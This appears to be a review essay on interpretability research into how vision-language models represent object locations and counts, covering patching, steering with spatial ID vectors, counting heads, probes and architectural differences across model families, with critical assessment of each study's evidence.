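They also tested questions about colour, using pairs of images in which two objects stay in the same places but exchange colours. In one example, replacing the vector at "backpack" did not change the answer. This fits the idea that the vector holds the backpack's location, which was the same in both images. Replacing the vectors at the colour words did change the answer, again in the middle layers. Across 100 such images, colour words had much more influence than other words. The researchers suggest that a colour word receives the location of that colour, and that the model then matches it with the location at the object's name. If so, the model would be using location to bind colours to objects, much as in the experiments on position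 IDs by Assouel and colleagues.

### Extracting a spatial ID

The researchers generated images in which they controlled the objects' locations, to isolate location from everything else that mirror swapping moves. They took 55 3D models of objects from Objaverse, a public collection, and placed pictures of them in pairs on a 4 by 4 grid over random natural backgrounds. With 90 pairs of objects, four object sizes and all 240 ways of placing two objects in 16 cells, this gave 86,400 images.

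For each image, they recorded the vector at the object's name in a middle layer. That vector represents the object itself as well as its location, so they subtracted the object's average over all cells. They then averaged the remainder over objects:

ID(i, j) = average over objects o of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)]

Here φ(o, i, j) is the vector at the name of object o when the object is in column i and row j, and φ̄(o) is the average of this vector over the 16 cells.

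The following invented example has two objects, two places and vectors of length 2.

| Word | Object on the left | Object on the right | Average | Left minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (6, 1) | (4, 3) | (5, 2) | (1, −1) |
| dog | (3, 6) | (−3, 8) | (0, 7) | (3, −1) |

Averaging the last column gives (2, −1) as the ID for "left". With only two places, the IDs are always opposites, so the ID for "right" is (−2, 1). To make the model treat a cup on the left as if it were on the right, we would subtract the first ID and add the second. This turns (6, 1) into (2, 3), which is near the cup's real vector for the right, (4, 3). The method works well only if location changes the vectors of different objects in roughly the same way.

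In the real models, the 16 IDs form an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical axis, and the vectors for the words "left" and "right" lie towards the matching sides. The IDs were similar when computed from far fewer pairs of objects, or from objects of different sizes. They were also similar when the question didn't ask about location ("Is there an x or y in the image?"), so the model seems to attach locations to the objects' names even when the question doesn't require them.

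However, the IDs contain more than a position on the grid. In the tests with fewer objects and with other sizes, the two axes explained at least about half of the variation in the IDs, which may leave much of it unexplained. In some models the two axes were also highly correlated, so a vector meant to move an object sideways might also move it vertically.

The design of the images also makes it hard to tell whether the IDs encode coordinates or order. When an object is in the leftmost column, the other object is to its right in 12 of the 15 remaining cells and never to its left. The ID for the far left could therefore mean "at the far left of the image" or "to the left of the other object". Extracting IDs separately from images in which the second object is always on the same side would help distinguish these two meanings.

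### Why the vector might be a copy of the position code

Kang and colleagues give a short derivation to explain why such vectors should appear in many different models. Suppose the visual token at grid position p is

x(p) = s(p) + Pψ(p) + ε(p)

where s(p) represents the content at p, ψ(p) is the model's position code, P is a matrix that converts this code into the backbone's coordinates, and ε(p) is a small remainder. Suppose also that an attention head at the word "cup" attends almost entirely to the token p* that shows the cup. The head then adds W_out·W_V·x(p*) to the word's vector, where W_V and W_out are the head's learned value and output matrices.

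Subtracting the average over all positions removes whatever stays the same when the cup moves. The original vector for "cup" cancels, and so does the cup's content, leaving

ID(p*) ≈ M(ψ(p*) − ψ̄), with M = W_out·W_V·P

where ψ̄ is the average position code. M doesn't depend on the object, so a cup and a dog in the same place get the same ID. The backbone can then compute its preference for "left" over "right" from the ID by a further linear step.

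The researchers call both assumptions very weak, but they're stronger than that. Qwen's encoder uses position only within attention, so its output needn't be a sum of content and position. The second is also doubtful, because objects usually cover many tokens, and the strip experiments showed that the tokens on an object don't reliably determine the answer by themselves.

To test the derivation, the researchers fitted a linear map from the position codes to the spatial IDs in three models. For Qwen, they had to construct the codes from the sine and cosine functions behind its rotations. A map restricted to three dimensions explained 85% of the variation in the IDs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 87% for LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B and 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A map restricted to two explained only 46 to 61%. The researchers suggest that the three dimensions are horizontal, vertical and radial.

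These figures are in-sample, meaning the researchers measured the fit on the same positions they used to produce it. With 16 positions, three arbitrary predictors would explain about a fifth of the variation, so the fit is clearly better than chance. But it doesn't show that the IDs come from the position code. The main components of a position code change smoothly across the image, so they would fit almost any vector that also changes smoothly with location. The mirrored column numbers that Cui, Yang and colleagues put into the encoder would allow a stronger test. If the word's ID is a copy of the code, it should move to the other side when only the code changes.

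Such vectors may not come only from position codes. Kang and colleagues found similar vectors for time in video models, including two that receive frame timing as text. They acknowledge that their derivation does not cover this.

### Steering with vectors from rendered objects

To steer a model, the researchers change the vector x at an object's name to

x + α|x|·(u(i, j) − u(3 − i, j))

where u(i, j) is the spatial ID for column i and row j, scaled to length 1, and |x| is the length of x. The columns run from 0 to 3, so 3 − i is the column on the opposite side. The researchers tried several values of α and chose 5 for all models.

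The first test used 100 COCO photographs and questions about left and right. Adding the ID for the rightmost column made "right" much more likely, and adding the ID for the leftmost column did the same for "left". The trend was the same whatever the model's original answer was.

Two further tests make it unlikely that the vector produced this result simply by promoting the word "right". In the first, the model had to say whether one object was near to or far from another. Moving the first object's ID to the right made "far" more likely when the second object was on the left, and "near" more likely when the second object was on the right. In the second test, the model had to say whether an object was between two others, and "yes" became more likely as the object's ID approached the space between them. The model therefore seems to combine the added location with the locations of the other objects.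 The results also suggest that the IDs represent something like coordinates, because order alone doesn't determine distance.

The main experiment used 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The researchers extracted IDs from each model separately and did not test one model's vectors in another. For each COCO-spatial question, they chose the IDs most likely to reverse the answer and counted a reversal whenever the less probable of the two answers became the more probable one. This experiment produced the median reversal rates mentioned earlier, about 64% for spatial IDs and 29.5% for noise.

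The paper gives the median for spatial IDs as 64.4% in a caption and 64.6% in the text. Both figures refer to the same quantity, so one is probably a slip, but both remain in the version that Kang and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026. The paper also gives an average "above-chance" effect of 43.6% without defining it. This can't be the gap between the medians for spatial IDs and noise, which is about 35 percentage points. It is most likely the difference between spatial IDs and noise in each model, averaged over the 11 models. An average of differences can be larger than a difference between medians, particularly if a few models respond very strongly.

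### Differences between models

The researchers show the results for all 11 models in a bar chart. They also give numbers for four models from a separate experiment, in which they varied both the words they extracted the IDs from and the words they added the IDs to. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the numbers are probably percentages of answers reversed.

| Model | IDs from object names, added to object names | IDs from object names, added to "left" and "right" | IDs from "left" and "right", added to object names |
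|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 81 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen-7B | 72 | 48 | 39 |
| LLaVA-7B | 46 | 26 | 31 |
| LLaVA-13B | 48 | 15 | 19 |

In all four models, IDs from object names worked best when the researchers added them to object names. This is good evidence that where a vector is added matters, not just its size. The other combinations had some effect too, perhaps because attention spreads location information to neighbouring words.

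Steering reversed far more answers in the two Qwen models than in the two LLaVA models, and the larger model in each pair wasn't clearly easier or harder to steer. Across the models in the study, those with higher accuracy on COCO-spatial were also easier to steer, even after the researchers subtracted the effect of noise. This correlation is somewhat surprising, since a model that is unsure of its answer should need only a small push to change it. It would make more sense if accurate models rely more heavily on the location at the object's name, though other differences between the families could also produce it.

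Photographs also have depth, which a flat grid can't represent. Moving IDs upwards in LLaVA-1.5-7B made the model more likely to answer "above", but also "in front". The model seems to mix up height and depth, though the paper is inconsistent about the details. The paper's text places "above" near "behind" on the grid, while a caption places it near "front".

### How strong the evidence is

Kang and colleagues took vectors from rendered objects and used them on COCO photographs in 11 models. This is the most direct test of transfer from constructed scenes to photographs among the studies discussed so far. Cui, Prakash and colleagues never tried a direction from coloured squares on COCO, and Assouel and colleagues computed new averages on photographs before intervening on them. The results from Kang and colleagues support the claims that the same vector works on both kinds of image within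 each model, and that the same kind of representation recurs across five model families.

The step from the renders to COCO is smaller than it may seem, because the renders already had natural backgrounds, although their objects sat in separate cells and never hid one another. Location vectors may also transfer especially easily at object names, since the word "cup" starts with the same embedding whether the cup is rendered or photographed, while the visual tokens on the two cups may differ considerably.

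The study also doesn't compare these vectors with spatial IDs from photographs, which would be the most informative comparison. Researchers could get objects' coordinates from COCO's outlines, fit the vectors at object names to those coordinates, and steer with the result. If the vectors from photographs reversed 90% of answers, compared with 64% for the vectors from renders, the transfer would be only partial. If both reversed 64%, the transfer would be complete, and the remaining answers would depend on something else.

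Steering strength is a more serious problem. At α = 5, each scaled ID is five times as long as the word's own vector. IDs from opposite columns point in roughly opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one from the other adds their horizontal parts together. This counts against the researchers' argument that subtracting the opposite ID brings the length back down. If the IDs formed a perfectly regular grid, an intervention with the outermost columns would add a vector about 7 to 9.5 times as long as the original. The backbone rescales vectors before each module, so later layers would receive mostly location and very little of the word.

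Such a strong intervention shows that later layers respond to the direction, but does not show that ordinary differences in location are large enough to determine the answer. A fairer test would leave the IDs at their original length, so that the added vector matched the typical difference between an object on the left and one on the right. If this smaller vector still reversed most answers, that would be much better evidence that the model normally uses spatial IDs on photographs.

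The large effect of noise suggests the same problem. Noise reversed 29.5% of the model's answers. Since a guess between "left" and "right" reverses the answer only half the time, noise would have to make the model guess on about 59% of the questions. The researchers also matched the length of the noise to that of a spatial ID. If they added only one noise vector, it probably disturbed the model less than the difference of two IDs did, and a fair control would reverse more than 29.5% of the answers.

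Even so, damage alone can't easily explain the median result. A model that had lost all information about location would reverse about 50% of its answers, but the median with spatial IDs was 64%. This argument doesn't work for the two LLaVA models in the table, which stayed just below 50%. The better evidence for LLaVA is a test in which the researchers steered it with vertical IDs and asked about left and right. Its answers didn't change, and horizontal IDs didn't affect its answers about above and below. General damage would have affected both kinds of question. The researchers call this test preliminary, and it would be worth repeating in models whose horizontal and vertical axes are correlated.

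The results would be easier to interpret if the questions had more than two possible answers, such as which of nine regions of a photograph contains the cup. A spatial ID for the top left should produce the answer "top left", whereas a damaged model would give that answer only about one time in nine.

### Object names or visual tokens

Kang and colleagues report that the object's name carries its location, while Cui, Prakash and colleagues report that the main location signal is in the visual tokens, including those for strips of background. These claims are compatible if they describe successive stages. The encoder would first put the location in the visual tokens, attention heads in the middle layers would copy it to the object names, and later heads would use it to produce the answer. The mirror-swap results fit this order, because the visual tokens matter early, the object names in the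 middle and the text as a whole late.

A training experiment also connects the stages. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B on rendered objects, changing only the MLPs in the last six blocks of its vision encoder. In one version, they added a penalty when the spatial ID at an object's name in layer 11 of the backbone differed from the correct one. Over 3,200 steps, the score on COCO-spatial rose from 77% to 91% with the penalty and to 85% without it. The runs were not repeated, so it is hard to know how much of this difference is due to chance. But the penalty fell from 0.75 to 0.33 although the backbone's weights stayed the same, so changes in the encoder do affect the spatial IDs at the object names.

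Cui, Prakash and colleagues' experiments with coloured squares seem to contradict this sequence. Exchanging strips changed the answer up to about layer 24 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 28 layers, whereas in the mirror-swap experiment the visual tokens lost their influence after the middle layers. The different kinds of question can explain this. A COCO-spatial question names both objects, so the model can attach a location to each name and then compare the locations. A question about the colour to the left of the green square doesn't name the square it asks for, so the model has no word to attach that square's location to and has to go back to the visual tokens in later layers to find the colour.

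To test whether the type of question explains the difference, researchers could ask about the same squares, "Is the red square to the left or right of the green one?" If the explanation is right, the strips should lose their influence earlier, and the words "red" and "green" should carry the squares' locations in the middle layers.

The two accounts disagree about which visual tokens supply the location. The derivation by Kang and colleagues assumes that the location information at the word "cup" comes from the token that shows the cup. The strip experiments suggest that it may also depend on the background above and below the cup. To test this, researchers could swap only the cup's tokens between two images, then swap the whole strip, and project the vector at "cup" onto the horizontal axis each time. If the derivation is right, swapping the cup's tokens alone should move the word's location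 to the other side.

It is also unclear whether all the location information passes through the object names. The model could write locations onto the names and still read the layout directly from the visual tokens when it answers. To test this on photographs, researchers could replace all visual tokens at the backbone's first layer with those from the mirrored image, while keeping the object names at their original vectors in every layer. If the original answer returned, the names would be the only important route. If the model still answered as for the mirrored image, it would be getting the layout some other way. If the result fell in between, the belief-shift measure could express the routes' relative contributions as a single number for each model.

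## Counting: from black dots to photographs

A VLM can attach a location to each object named in a question about left and right, but "How many cats are there?" has no word for any single cat, and the count describes the whole group. *Counting Circuits* uses images of black dots to trace where Qwen2.5-VL-7B stores the count instead, then tests whether training on such images helps with photographs.

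### From the image to the end of the prompt

Each image is a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels, divided into a 12 by 12 grid of cells. The generator picks one to ten cells and draws a small dot of fixed size in the centre of each. At this image size, each of Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens covers exactly one cell. An image with five dots therefore gives the backbone five tokens with a dot and 139 without, a much neater separation than in any photograph.

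For the patching experiment, the researchers made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but a different number of dots, such as three and five. They patched one group of tokens at a time, layer by layer, and recorded how often the answer changed to the other image's number.

Replacing all the image tokens in early layers changed the answer. This is bound to happen at the first layer, where the replacement amounts to showing the model the other image. The sharp drop in the effect from layer 15 on is more informative. Replacing the last prompt token, which belongs to the marker that opens the model's turn, had a growing effect that peaked at layer 23. The count therefore seems to move from the image tokens to the end of the prompt between layers 15 and 22. The words of the question hardly mattered, unlike the object names in the experiments on location.

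InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same handover. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the image tokens also lost their influence, but the last prompt token didn't take over.

One limitation is that all the dots are the same size, so five dots also contain more black than three. The tokens might pass on the amount of black rather than the number of dots, and later layers might convert that amount into a count. Testing pairs of images with equal black areas but different numbers of dots would distinguish these possibilities. The difference matters for photographs, where one cat close to the camera can cover more tokens than five distant ones.

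### The 43 heads

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's backbone has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, or 784 heads in total. The researchers patched each head's output separately and measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the other number. They called a head important if it scored above 0.05, and 43 heads (5.5%) met that threshold.

They built a tool called HeadLens to interpret the heads. It takes what a single head adds to the residual stream, applies a correction learned for that layer, and converts the result into word probabilities as the model's last layer would. They use these words and the heads' attention patterns to describe four kinds of head.

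| Kind | Location | Main source of information | Decoded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Mostly layer 1 | Image regions with objects | Colours and shapes |
| Cross-modal routing | Mostly layers 18 to 24 | Image | Some numbers |
| Counting aggregation | Late layers, especially 26 | Mostly text positions | The model's answer |
| Awareness | One head each in layers 23 and 26 | Not specified | "1" if anything is present; words about difficulty |

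The evidence for the four kinds of heads is uneven. A published list of the 20 most important heads includes none before layer 16, so the case for the visual grounding heads rests on their attention and decoded words. The evidence is much better for three heads in layer 26, which score between 0.72 and 0.80. For one of them, the correct number was among the ten most likely decoded words 92% of the time.

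The figure of 43 is less certain. The twentieth head on the list scores 0.054, so another 23 heads would have to score between 0.050 and 0.054. More likely, the list leaves out some heads or uses a slightly different score.

### Are dots the easy case?

Researchers use dots because they expect dots to be simple. To test this, *Counting Circuits* compares dots with coloured polygons and with 180 photorealistic scenes of cats, cars and other familiar things. These scenes come from an image generator, but the paper also uses two benchmarks of real photographs, PixMo-Count and CountBenchQA. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

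| Model | Dots | Polygons | Generated scenes | PixMo-Count | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 53.7% | 73.5% | 58.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 70.3% | 88.8% | 58.8% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1% | 33.3% | 54.3% | 31.9% | 42.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B did much better on the generated scenes than on dots. The researchers attribute this to training data, which contain many more pictures of cats than of dots on a white canvas. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse on the generated scenes, but the gap was 2.6 points on only 180 scenes and could easily be due to chance.

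Whether counting is harder in photographs than in dot images depends on the benchmark. All three models did better on CountBenchQA than on dots, but both Qwen models did considerably worse on PixMo-Count. Dot images are simple for the experimenter, who knows where every object is, but they may be unfamiliar to the model.

Models also make different kinds of errors on dots and on realistic images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were within one of the correct number on 96% of the dot images and 91% of the generated scenes, but its average error was about three times as large on the scenes (0.79 compared with 0.25). When it miscounted dots, it was usually off by one, but on the scenes it was occasionally far off. An explanation of why it miscounts dots may therefore not account for its errors on realistic images.

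Other studies also suggest that visual simplicity is a poor guide to difficulty. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, asked seven VLMs to count magenta circles and then added other shapes as distractors. Accuracy fell in most models, but InternVL3's rose by 7.5 points when the distractors were small red stars. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) gave models simple tools for marking objects. One mid-tier VLM that had only been guessing when shown fifty dots could then count them exactly, but most others did no better or got worse.

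LLaVA-1.5-7B gets about three in four dot images wrong, so patching it on dots mainly shows how it fails. The handover might be missing because the models really differ, or LLaVA might use the last prompt token on familiar scenes, which it counts better.

### Training on dots and testing on photographs

The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on 8,000 images, half with dots and half with polygons. They trained the models to give the correct number and, in layers that their analysis had picked out, also rewarded attention to the objects. They also sharpened the attention of the counting heads, which requires no training.

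Qwen2.5-VL-7B's headline gain was 8.36 percentage points on counting benchmarks unlike its training images. This is the average of an 11.35-point gain on the generated scenes and a 5.36-point gain on the photographs in PixMo-Count. The next table gives the gains for all three models in percentage points.

| Model | Dots | Polygons | Generated scenes | PixMo-Count | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
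| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.1 | 25.4 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2 | 23.1 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.2 | 39.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

All of these are gains, which is fairly good evidence that training on simple images helps with realistic ones. But LLaVA's accuracy on dots rose from 24% to 75%, while its accuracy on PixMo-Count hardly changed. A model can evidently learn to count dots without getting much better at counting in photographs.

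Much of the improvement also doesn't depend on the circuit. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the generated scenes and PixMo-Count by 4.6 points, more than half of the total gain. The attention reward added 2.1 points, and sharpening the heads added 1.7. Giving the same treatment to randomly chosen heads would test whether these two smaller gains depend on having found the right heads.

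Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on three general benchmarks also rose by 1.54 points, from 58.05% to 59.59%. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 1.03 of these points. As a control, the researchers trained the same model to name the colour or shape of a single object. It learned this almost perfectly, but its general average fell by 0.3 points, so not all visual training produces the gain seen with counting. However, the control used fewer images, trained a different set of weights, and required answers in words instead of numbers. Training the model to read a printed number would test whether practice at giving numerical answers explains part of the gain.

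Even a large training gain would be weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than an intervention on photographs. Training changes the model's weights, so it may create or strengthen a route that the original model didn't use. It can also improve answers without improving counting, for example by teaching a model to reply with a bare number or to favour different numbers when unsure. Qwen3-VL-8B provides some evidence against this last explanation. After training on one to ten objects, it also improved on images with 11 to 20 objects, from 35% to 48%, although those objects were dots and the images were not photographs.

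A lack of improvement is ambiguous too. LLaVA might count dots and cats with the same heads but fail on PixMo-Count because it can't recognise half-hidden objects. Improving those heads would then make little difference. Intervening on the original model avoids these problems because it tests which parts the model uses to answer a question about a photograph.

### Reading the count with a probe

Alghisi and colleagues traced counting with probes instead of patching. They showed models one to nine identical shapes on a black background and trained linear probes to predict the number of shapes. The average of the vision encoder's vectors already contained enough information to count them. In LLaVA-OneVision, a probe on the backbone's final vector was almost always right, but the model's own answers were about 30 percentage points less accurate. They concluded that most errors arise in the output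 layer, which converts the final vector into words.

*Counting Circuits* objects that such stimuli are too simple for probes to be informative, because a linear probe can easily exceed 99% accuracy before the VLM has processed the input.

A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose n of an image's N tokens contain a dot and have the vector d, while the rest have the background vector b. Their average is

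v̄ = b + (n/N)(d − b)

The average over the image tokens moves along a straight line as the number of dots, n, increases, so a linear probe can recover n although nothing in the network has counted the dots. Moving the probe to the end of the prompt doesn't fully solve this, because an attention head that attends equally to every image token would copy the same average there. This shortcut is much less useful in photographs, where objects vary in size and appearance.

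Alghisi and colleagues ran their probes only on the simple shapes, but they retrained the output layer of five models on shapes and, separately, on photographs. Average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 78.1% on shapes and from 57.8% to 62.2% on photographs. Retraining removed about 44% of the errors on shapes but only 11% on photographs. The researchers suggest that complex scenes and an uneven mix of objects explain the difference. It could also mean that a larger share of the errors on photographs arises before the output layer.

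The best reply to the objection is to show that the model uses the direction a probe finds. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, using InternVL2-1B and simple shapes. When the model gave a wrong number, they added a vector pointing from the probe's direction for that number to its direction for the correct number. This raised accuracy from about 27% to 46% on shapes of varied colour and form, while adding random directions did not help.

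This makes it unlikely that the probe found something irrelevant to the answer. However, the researchers used the correct answer to choose each direction. If the directions only make particular numbers more likely, the method would work even when the model had no correct count to recover. Steering correct answers towards wrong numbers would test this. If that worked equally well, the experiment would show only that the directions control the answer.

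El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained probes on photographs from CountBench, but used them to detect likely errors rather than to steer the model. When a probe flagged an answer, they told the model that it was wrong and asked again. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 8.7 points in four models. Asking again on every photograph worked about as well, so the gain comes largely from the second attempt, and the probe mainly avoids unnecessary retries. The researchers say that whether their synthetic data transfers to real-world settings remains unverified.

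*Counting Circuits* also uses a probe, but averages only the tokens inside the objects' outlines. This removes the shortcut in the formula, because the average over dot tokens alone would be d whatever the number of dots. On dots and on photographs from CountBenchQA, the probe's accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. The researchers take this as confirmation of the handover. But the probe reads image tokens, and patching showed that these lose their influence on the answer in the same layers. The count may therefore be easiest to read from image tokens once they no longer affect the answer.

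### Interventions on photographs

*Counting Circuits* includes one intervention on photographs that could show that a model uses the same components for dots and photographs. For dots and for the photographs in PixMo-Count, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset and listed the 20 heads whose replacement did the most harm. They compared the two lists using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. They report high similarity, but only in a chart.

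Two random lists of 20 from 784 heads would share about half a head on average, so a substantial overlap is unlikely to be chance. But the shared heads may be those that write a number at the end, whatever its source. The researchers also found that counting shares more than a third of its critical heads with tasks such as mathematical reasoning, whose answers are often numbers. Repeating the comparison with questions that ask the model to read a house number would show how much of the overlap is specific to counting.

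Sengupta and colleagues changed the backbone's attention on both synthetic images and photographs. Without any intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B counted the objects correctly in 33% of the synthetic images, which had textured backgrounds and up to 50 objects, and in 22% of the photographs. Its average relative error was about twice as large on the photographs.

Doubling attention to the objects' tokens in the middle layers cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the synthetic images to 11% but left it at 22% on the photographs. The relative error more than tripled on the synthetic images, from 0.08 to 0.27, but rose only from 0.168 to 0.195 on the photographs. These middle layers include those where *Counting Circuits* finds the handover. If the model reads objects from the image the same way in both cases, the intervention should have done more harm on the photographs than it did.

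But there are less interesting explanations. The segmentation model that outlined the objects may have missed more of them in the photographs, which would weaken the intervention there. The reported accuracies are also consistent with a sample of only about 50 photographs. Strengthening attention to objects and weakening it to the background in late layers gave Qwen3-VL-8B its best result on photographs, a rise from 22% to 26%, which in a sample that size would be two more correct answers.

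A more direct test would patch between the two kinds of image. Researchers could run Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five dots and on a photograph of three cats, then move the vector at the last prompt token from the first run into the second. If that vector carries a number regardless of what the model is counting, the model should answer "five" to the question about cats. At layer 23 or later, this would be weak evidence because the vector may already hold the word "five". Patching in the handover layers, and patching individual routing heads, would show whether the representation built from dots also works on a photograph. The test doesn't require two photographs that differ only in the number of cats.

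## How differences in architecture move or change a mechanism

In the experiments with black dots, the count moved to the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but not in LLaVA-1.5. VLMs differ in how their encoders mark position, how much of the image each visual token covers, how visual information reaches the backbone, and how developers trained them. Some of these differences only change which layers or tokens a mechanism appears in, while others could lead a model to use a different algorithm.

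### How the encoder marks position

An encoder with learned absolute position vectors adds one such vector to each patch before the first layer:

x̃(a) = x(a) + e(a)

Here x(a) is the content of patch a, and e(a) is the vector the model has learned for that patch's position. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* gives LLaVA-1.5 as an example. Its encoder numbers the patches row by row, and since every image has the same size, each number always corresponds to the same position. The paper plots the position vectors in two dimensions, where they form distinct rows and columns even though the numbering has only one dimension.

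Qwen2.5-VL accepts images of different sizes, so patch 30 may be in the second row of one image and the third row of another. Its encoder uses two-dimensional rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the patches. Instead, each attention head rotates one part of its queries and keys according to the patch's column x, and another part according to its row y. The attention score between patches a and b is then

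score(a, b) = Re[q₁(a) k₁(b)* exp(iθ(x_a − x_b)) + q₂(a) k₂(b)* exp(iθ(y_a − y_b))]

The formula treats pairs of numbers in the query and key as complex numbers. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and θ sets how fast the rotation changes with distance. The formula uses only the differences between the patches' columns and between their rows, so if both patches move three columns to the right, their score stays the same.

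With learned position vectors, the attention score can depend on where the two patches are, not just on the distance between them. The values a head copies also contain the position vector e(b), so attention can pass a patch's position to other patches. In a rotary encoder, the values contain no position at first, so the encoder has to compute coordinates indirectly. For example, it can use the edges of the image, since patches in the first column have no neighbours on their left.

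This difference affects when the encoder represents order. The strips that Cui, Prakash and colleagues found were present from the start in Gemma's encoder, which uses learned position vectors, but formed gradually in Qwen2-VL's, which uses rotary position embeddings. By layer 10, the two encoders looked much the same. On background tokens in a square's column, the probe gave the matching label an average probability of 0.76 in Gemma and 0.74 in Qwen2-VL, compared with 0.23 and 0.25 elsewhere in the image.

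The researchers suggest that rotary encoding produces strips because tokens in the same column as a square have the same horizontal offset from it, so they attend to it similarly. They didn't test this explanation, but two quite different position encodings seem to produce similar representations.

The position code doesn't determine whether the backbone uses the encoder's representation of order. Probes could read vertical order from Gemma's encoder as easily as horizontal order, but exchanging strips changed Gemma's answers only when the squares were in a horizontal row. The encoder and its position code were the same in both cases, so something else must explain why the backbone uses the encoder's representation of horizontal order but not vertical order.

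### How much of the image a token covers

Each of Qwen2-VL's merged visual tokens covers 28 by 28 pixels. Pixtral-12B doesn't merge patches, and its tokens cover 16 by 16 pixels. A cup 112 pixels wide therefore spans four tokens in Qwen2-VL and seven in Pixtral.

This makes it hard to run the same intervention on different models. The table shows the token grids and strip widths that Cui, Prakash and colleagues used for the coloured squares. The last column gives the total number of tokens in the left and right strips, assuming that each strip runs the full height of the image.

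| Model | Token grid | Width of a square | Width of a strip | Tokens exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL | 12 × 12 | 2 | 4 | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| Gemma-3-4b | 16 × 16 | 3 | 3 | 96 of 256 (38%) |
| Pixtral-12B | 15 × 15 | 2 | 2 | 60 of 225 (27%) |

In the Qwen models, the exchange replaced everything except the middle third of the image. In Pixtral, the strips were only as wide as the squares, so the background between the squares kept its original tokens. A weaker effect in Pixtral could mean that its encoder supplies less information about order, or that much of this information is in tokens the researchers didn't exchange. Gemma's strips were also no wider than its squares, and exchanging them still worked for horizontal rows. But Gemma's encoder adds position to every token from the start, so its narrow strips may contain more of the signal than those in another encoder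 would.

### Where visual information enters the backbone

Cui, Prakash and colleagues changed Qwen2-VL's answers by exchanging strips at the input of its backbone. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the same exchange had no effect at the backbone's input but changed the answers from layer 1 on.

Qwen3-VL's backbone produces its own order information, but much too late to explain this effect at layer 1. The researchers removed the encoder's order information and exchanged the squares' tokens, as they had done with Qwen2-VL-7B. The answers then changed only when they made the exchange in layers 12 to 23.

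The researchers attribute that early effect to DeepStack, which feeds features from intermediate encoder layers into the first layers of Qwen3-VL's backbone. An exchange at the input doesn't alter these features, so the model still receives the original order through them. If this is right, Qwen3-VL uses the same algorithm as Qwen2-VL but receives the information by a different route.

Exchanging only the injected features would test this explanation directly. One other result is harder to reconcile with it. Adding probe directions to the visual tokens at the input corrected four of Qwen3-VL's six errors on COCO-spatial and all three of its errors on the What'sUp composites, while random directions corrected none. If the model takes the order from the injected features, it isn't obvious why strengthening the order signal in the input tokens should help. Steering may have worked through a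 signal that the model doesn't normally rely on, but nine errors are too few to be sure.

Other VLMs, such as LLaMA-3.2-Vision, pass visual features to the backbone through additional cross-attention layers instead of putting visual tokens in the text sequence. In these layers, the text tokens supply the queries and the encoder's output supplies the keys and values. LLaMA-3.2-Vision's backbone doesn't update the visual features, so it can't build order information on the squares' tokens as Qwen2-VL's backbone can. Researchers also can't exchange visual tokens in its middle layers, because those layers don't contain any.

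Kang and colleagues also found spatial IDs in LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B, which receives image information through cross-attention rather than as visual tokens in the sequence. So a model doesn't seem to need those tokens to write an object's location onto the object's name.

### Does Pixtral use a different algorithm?

Pixtral-12B is the model most likely to determine order in a different way. Exchanging strips at the backbone's input or in its first seven layers had no effect. It changed the answers only in layers 8 to 17, and only weakly for most vertical arrangements. After the researchers removed the encoder's order information, exchanging the squares' tokens changed the answers in the same layers. They conclude that Pixtral's backbone seems to construct the order itself, with little help from the encoder.

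They also compared accuracy before and after removing the encoder's order information. The table includes Qwen2-VL-2B for comparison.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B, before | 55% | 55% | 63% |
| Pixtral-12B, after | 41% | 78% | 42% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, before | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, after | 62% | 51% | 19% |

Qwen2-VL-2B did much worse on all three kinds of image. Pixtral did worse on two of them but considerably better on shapes, which fits the idea that it doesn't depend on the encoder for order. However, Pixtral's accuracy had little room to fall, because it started only slightly above the 50% that a model could reach by ruling out the middle item and guessing.

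The researchers suggest that Pixtral's accuracy on the squares is low because it has no order signal from the encoder and has to rely on its backbone. Its results on photographs make this doubtful. On the What'sUp composites, Pixtral was right 44% of the time when it had to complete a sentence with an object's name, but 97% of the time when the question offered two objects to choose from, even under the strict scoring with both option orders. Under the same scoring, it answered 90% of the COCO-spatial questions correctly, compared with 53% for Gemma. Pixtral can clearly tell left from right in photographs, so its low score on the squares may come largely from the format of the question.

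The patching evidence is also limited. The researchers had only 50 pairs of images for Pixtral, because it rarely answered both questions in a pair correctly. They had far fewer pairs for some tests without the encoder's order information. The narrow strips may also have missed part of the encoder's signal.

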